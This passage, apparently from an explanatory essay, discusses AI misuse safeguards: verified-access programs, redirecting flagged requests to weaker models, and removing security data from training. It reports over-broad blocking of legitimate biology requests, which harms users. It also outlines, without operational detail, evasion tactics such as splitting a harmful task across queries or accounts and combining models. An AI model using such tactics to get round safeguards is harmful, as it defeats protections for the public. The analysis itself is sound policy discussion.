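| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
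| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users covered | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Proof of professional testing, such as certifications or accreditation | Authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access isn't enough |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

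An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization provides its legal name, address and registration number. In-house and government testing teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which is the evidence missing from the earlier phishing example.

Access for biology research is more restricted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits it to organizations, which must have a research purpose that fits their mission and someone responsible for preventing misuse by insiders. They must report any suspected unauthorized access or misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program for organizations whose legitimate research triggers the company's safeguards.

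Checking a claim makes it much stronger evidence than the claim alone. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 has a harmful goal, and that the check admits 80 percent of harmless applicants but only 5 percent of harmful ones. The odds of a harmful goal among the people admitted are then

(1 / 999) × (0.05 / 0.80) ≈ 1 / 16,000

These rates are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. The check also confirms a person's identity and job, not what they will do with the answers. The scientists on the virus research platform that Anthropic shut down could have proved their profession, although an identity check might have revealed they were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

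### What verified users still can't do

Anthropic's program relaxes only its cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology restrictions as everyone else. Every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It also forbids any request that states a malicious intent. A firm that already has access for its own systems still needs separate approval for client work.

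Verified users are still monitored. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to all users, and the cyber program normally requires participants to let the company keep their data and have people review automated flags. Organizations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption when they use the program for their own internal work.

### Objections to verified access

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one. In the example above, about one in 16,000 people admitted would have a harmful goal. If thieves stole ten of those 16,000 accounts, nearly all the remaining danger would come from the stolen accounts.

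Both companies have taken steps against this. Since September 1, 2026, individuals in OpenAI's program have needed a hardware-backed passkey, which is a login credential tied to a physical device. A fake login page therefore can't collect a reusable password. Those without a passkey go back to ordinary access. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 its Defense tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. The hacktivist who used stolen keys for a month would have had to keep stealing new ones. These rules don't help much if an intruder controls a computer where a verified user is already logged in.

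Verification also favors people who work for established institutions. Independent researchers, however skilled, can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not permission to develop exploits. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof must be at least a year old and have two certified testers. Anthropic reviews Specialized applications with the US government, which might discourage a power company outside the US from applying.

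Independent biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims, but offers less restricted service only to selected institutions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits the company's specialized biology model to approved organizations with a business agreement and academic labs at US universities. These limits may be justified where one mistake could contribute to an epidemic, but they also mean some qualified people will never get a useful answer.

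The third objection is that the provider acquires identity documents. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a theft. If the provider also keeps the user's messages, a breach could connect a real name to notes on unfixed flaws. A separate company could check the documents and tell the provider only whether the person passed, but that company would then become an attractive target.

Verification doesn't necessarily require less personal data than intent inference. A provider could check someone's profession once and then stop studying their messages, but current programs generally check the profession and keep studying the messages too. The tradeoff is still better than with ordinary monitoring, because people choose to apply and know that the company is checking them. Everyone else can keep their documents private and accept the normal restrictions.

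Verified access helps against split tasks by letting a provider restrict some of the parts. In the earlier example of a task that needs three answers, a provider could block the rarest question by default and let the 30 harmless people who ask it each month verify themselves to get an answer. This doesn't work for the question that 10,000 people ask, because the provider can't reasonably check the identity of all of them. Identity checks also make it harder for one attacker to spread the restricted parts over several accounts, since each account needs its own identity.

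### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

A provider can also withhold a dangerous ability from unverified users and still give them an answer. When a classifier stops a request to Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's system sends it to a less capable model.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 answers the redirected biology and chemistry requests, and Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive cybersecurity. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that replied. The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps unless the user turns it off, but developers who use the API have to set it up themselves. Opus's own safeguards may also block the request.

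Redirecting makes false alarms much less harmful. A student whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, and probably a good one, since other models could answer most of the medical exam questions that Fable 5 missed. A harmful user gets only the uplift that Opus provides. The provider can therefore redirect requests on much weaker evidence than it would need to refuse them.

Anthropic initially used this freedom very broadly. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to delay its release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related redirections by about 85 percent. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and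 molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but does not say how many such requests now get through.

The weaker answer may be a real loss for a professional. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development because so many requests switch. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any output. The charge is meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but it also means that some users pay for false alarms.

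How well this method withstands a split task depends on how broad the classifier is. A classifier that redirects nearly all virology requests will also redirect many innocent-looking parts of a split task, because it detects the subject rather than the goal. Narrowing it helps students but may let more of those parts reach the stronger model. In cybersecurity, many parts look like ordinary programming, so a broad classifier would redirect much of the work people buy the model for.

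An attacker might also combine the two models, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Opus is much better protected than the weak models in that experiment, but it still makes sense for Anthropic to monitor the two models' conversations together.

Redirection needs no identity documents and no record of earlier conversations. The classifier checks whatever the model reads, including the current conversation, files, search results and the assistant's memory. That can still intrude on privacy if the memory contains personal details. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says its work on the safeguards also includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals", which it doesn't specify. If these include a user's past behavior, the method also judges the person.

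### Removing material from training

None of these controls works once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the company's filters, and the company can't take the weights back. The model's own refusals may not help much either. In government tests of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

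Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself in the model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the new model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

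Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

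| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |

Removing the material canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of the skill evidently came from elsewhere, probably from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

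Moonshot's stated aim was to keep an open release from extending what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model harmless. By its own figures it succeeded, because the released version scores below DeepSeek's model and the unmodified version would have scored above it. But an attacker who wants the more capable model can use DeepSeek's instead. Someone with the weights can also train Kimi further on security material and perhaps recover what Moonshot removed.

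If a model truly lacked an ability, it would offer protection that no filter can, because splitting a task wouldn't help with the parts that required the ability. But a model that solves 81 percent of the tasks doesn't lack the ability, and Glukhov and colleagues found that splitting questions still worked on a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge.

Removing a skill from a model requires no information about users, so it is the best of these methods for privacy. But it removes the skill for everyone, including defenders. A security team whose request goes to a weaker Claude model can apply for verified access, while a team using Kimi can't get the missing skill back by proving its identity. Moonshot argues that an open model still helps such teams, for example by letting them audit old code that rarely gets a security review.
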